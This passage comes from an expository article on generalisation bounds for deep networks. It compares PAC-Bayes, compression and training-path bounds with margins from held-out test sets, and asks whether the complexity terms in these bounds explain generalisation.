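The other surrogates also rely on held-out data, though less obviously. For CIFAR-10, the researchers pretrained the PAC-Bayes surrogate on 60 or 70 per cent of the training set, centred the prior on the result, and computed the bound on the remaining images. The divergence was only 1.6, so the posterior had hardly moved from the prior. The compression surrogate started from a network pretrained on half the data, and the best bound came from a change of about 30 bytes that improved the network little, if at all. In both cases, the bound is close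 to a test of the pretrained network on held-out images.

### Bounds on the path of training

Another recent approach drops the fixed hypothesis class and considers only the weights that the optimiser visits during training. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* shows that most of these results have the same form. The largest generalisation gap along the path is at most of order

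$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{complexity of the path}+\text{dependence on the data}+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

One can measure the path's complexity by linking the points it visits into the shortest possible tree and adding up the branch lengths, each raised to a power between 0 and 1. If the path stays mostly within a few clusters, most branches are short and the total is small. Other versions use the path's fractal dimension or an effective number of distinct points.

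The path depends on the training set, so the bound needs a term for how much the path reveals about that set. According to the survey, no usable bound on this term is known for stochastic gradient descent or Adam, the optimisers used in practice.

Work from 2026 replaces the term with a stability assumption, in which the limit $\beta$ applies to the losses along the whole path. The bound then holds only on average over samples and is proportional to $\beta^{1/3}$. If $\beta=1/n$ and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound on 50,000 examples is at least 0.11, even for a path with zero complexity. Halving the bound takes eight times as much data. The survey compares these results by their assumptions and gives no numerical values for trained networks.

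### Compared with a held-out set

Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points for 10,000 fresh examples whatever the error rate, but the margin can be smaller for accurate networks. If a network gets 1.8 per cent of the examples wrong, an exact binomial calculation puts its true error below about 2.0 per cent. Dziugaite and Roy could have set aside 5,000 of their 55,000 images and used them to bound the ordinary network's error at about 4 per cent. Their bound was 16.1 per cent, for a randomised network with nearly twice the ordinary network's test error.

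The same is true of the newest bounds. Zhu and colleagues estimate the student's training accuracy from 4,096 sampled tasks and allow 2.2 points for sampling error. Adding the complexity term brings the total margin to 6 to 11 points. If they had kept those tasks out of training, the margin would have been little more than 2.2 points.

A test set also remains useful after a fair amount of reuse. If someone compares 1,000 finished networks on the same 10,000 test examples and chooses the best, the margin of error grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points.

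Even on the smallest dataset used by Lamb and colleagues, holding out 200 of the 792 examples for testing gives a margin of about 9 points, compared with about 17 for the bound on the 80-bit adaptor at a training error of 10 per cent. The remaining 592 examples are probably enough to fit an adaptor that small. This weakens their argument that bounds computed on the training data are useful when labelled examples are scarce, since none have to be set aside for testing.

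Bounds below 1 also take computing time to obtain. Dziugaite and Roy's method needs a second training run, and Zhu and colleagues' method needs a teacher and a student network. Even Than and Phan's formula requires the training error, which took 58 hours to compute for their largest network on one older graphics processor.

### What an explanation would need

A held-out set gives a better estimate of test error with less work, so these bounds are mainly useful if their complexity terms help explain generalisation. A useful term would rise and fall with the generalisation gap when someone changes the labels, the width or the number of examples.

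Dziugaite and Roy's divergence passes the test on labels, since it was about 40 times larger for random labels than for true ones, but it fails the test on width. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments with five types of adaptor, description length ordered the bounds correctly in 39 of 40 cases, but this is close to automatic because the bounds are calculated mainly from it. On the largest dataset, the adaptors with the shortest descriptions had higher test errors than ordinary LoRA.

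These bounds also do not explain whatever goes into the prior. When a prior comes from a network trained on 70 per cent of the data, a tiny divergence shows that training on the remaining 30 per cent changed the network little, but not why the first 70 per cent produced a good network. Similarly, an 80-bit adaptor has a good bound because the 8-billion-weight model beneath it was already a capable judge, and the bound takes that model as given.

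Finally, the bound should apply to the models that ordinary training produces. Zhu and colleagues' student models show that good models with very short descriptions exist close to the base model. Their teacher models, trained in the standard way, were more accurate, but standard LoRA adaptors on the same base model gave vacuous bounds.
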